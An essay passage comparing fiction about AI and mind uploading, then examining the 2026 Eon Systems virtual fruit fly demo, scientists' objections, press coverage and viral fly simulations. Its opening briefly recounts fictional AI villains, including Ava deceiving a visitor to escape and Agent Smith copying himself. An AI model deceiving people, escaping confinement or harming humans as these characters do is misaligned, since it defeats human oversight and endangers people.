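Fiction about AI has more famous villains than fiction about uploaded people. HAL 9000 kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. In *Ex Machina* (2014), an inventor uses data from his search engine to build the mind of a robot named Ava. She persuades a visitor to help her escape, then leaves him locked in a remote house. AI also has the better-known villain who copies himself, Agent Smith, a program in the *Matrix* sequels who overwrites other people with copies of himself until he fills a city.

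An AI is a more familiar threat to the whole human race in fiction than an uploaded person is, although there are also plenty of lovable machines, from R2-D2 to WALL-E, and stories in which people abuse robots that deserve better. In *SOMA*, uploaded people are among the victims of a dangerous AI that runs an undersea station. The AI has orders to keep humanity alive, and it carries them out by keeping ruined bodies breathing and loading old brain scans into robots.

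If audiences treated such stories as evidence, they would probably think uploads less dangerous than AI, but they wouldn't necessarily favour emulation, because pity can produce as much opposition as fear. "Lena", for example, gives a reader almost no reason to fear Acevedo and several reasons to forbid anyone from making another scan like his.

Stories may also influence opinions of uploading more than opinions of AI. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* can compare Skynet with the chatbot on her phone, and may conclude that the film was silly or ahead of its time. She has no real uploaded person to compare with Will Caster in *Transcendence*, since the closest case in the news involves a fly.

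### The fruit fly of March 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walked around a sandpit, cleaned itself and ate some banana while a brain-shaped cloud of dots flickered beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

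*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written soon afterwards, explains how the demonstration worked. Eon had joined a published model of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to a published model of a fly's body. The two ran in a loop:

1. Something happened in the virtual world, such as dust settling on the antennae, and activated the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model ran for 15 milliseconds.
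3. Software read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and turned it into a command such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom".
4. The body carried out the command, which changed what the fly sensed next.

The problem with the last step is that the body model could already walk and groom. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command from the brain into coordinated movements of six legs, and the demonstration included none of these neurons. A few lines of code that made the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. Most of the flickering dots came from a separate model of the visual system, which had little effect on what the fly did. Eon acknowledged these points in a technical post, but far fewer people read that than saw the video.

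The Carboncopies Foundation calls this a "puppet effect". A good enough body model could turn random signals into movement that looked like a fly's. To show it had emulated the brain, Eon would need to compare the model's internal activity with a real fly's, including when the fly was doing nothing in particular.

A company could disguise a faulty human emulation in a similar way. If the emulated brain produced only muddled fragments of speech, a language model could turn them into fluent sentences in the dead woman's voice. Her family would recognise her, and viewers might come to trust her, although they would mostly be trusting machine-learning AI.

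Other neuroscientists objected that much of the fly was missing. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates of Harvard pointed out that "the fly does not fly" and that Eon hadn't explained the 91 per cent figure. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon said the model lacked crucial details such as the strength of the connections between neurons. The virtual fly also combined information from several animals, so it wasn't an upload of any particular fly. Andregg stood by the claim, but told The Verge that uploading comes in levels and that this was a "minimum viable product".

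### What the headlines made of it

Some outlets repeated the company's description. Barrientos (2026), in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, wrote that the fly walked and groomed "exactly like its biological counterpart". Al Bawaba's *'Humans are next': Scientists upload a fruit fly's brain into a computer* (2026) reported that concerns had "flooded social media". Others were sceptical. Wright answered the title question of *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* with "We're not holding our breath". The article also quoted the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who thinks it is a category error to infer that a simulation of something conscious has experiences.

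Andregg had also made the safety argument to this audience. He wrote that a few laboratories were building opaque AI systems while everybody else hoped for the best, and that a good upload would be a better option because it would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". He was describing the reader's own upload, which is the easiest kind to trust. He also promised that it would be editable and faster than real time, but he didn't discuss how editing or speed might affect those values, or what other people's uploads would be like.

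Neither Wright nor The Verge's article discussed the argument that emulation could be a safer alternative to AI. They discussed whether the fly was real, whether it could be conscious and whether humans would follow. Someone who learned about emulation from this coverage would have seen it presented as a marvel or as hype, and might never have heard the safety argument.

### Ten thousand copies of the same fly

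More simulated flies appeared in September. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, made by Google, the Janelia research campus and others. Eon's fly had lacked the nerve cord. A day later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, posted a video of a fly in the game *Minecraft*, controlled by a simulation built from the map with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Ferreira (2026), in *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*, the video had millions of views within a day. Other people soon had the fly trading bitcoin, cutting doner kebab and writing LinkedIn posts, and one gave it a virtual heaven to retire to.

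Many of these flies were even less like uploads than they looked. Mineault (2026) traced the code behind some of them in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been overtrained on a single song and hardly used its eyes. Mineault stressed that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the simulations weren't conscious.

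Some people worried about the fly anyway. Ferreira found moral debates on Reddit and other forums, and Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the fly. Even the joking coverage sometimes treated the fly as if it had a will of its own. *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (Bentley, 2026) has a headline in which modders "forced it to play Doom".

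In March, The Verge's article asked what would happen if somebody could make 10,000 of the "same" fly. By September, strangers were running their own versions of one fly's wiring and giving it whatever job amused them, much as happens to Acevedo in "Lena". The simulations were crude and the animal was a fly, so this is weak evidence of how people would treat a human scan. But it shows how quickly a brain map can gain thousands of users once anyone can download it.

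The evidence of public reaction to either wave comes from posts, view counts and forum threads. View counts don't show whether viewers were delighted, alarmed or indifferent, and people who comment are rarely typical of those who watch. A representative poll could measure how many people felt sorry for the fly. It would be much less useful for measuring fear, because a fly that plays *Doom* badly doesn't need to be controlled.
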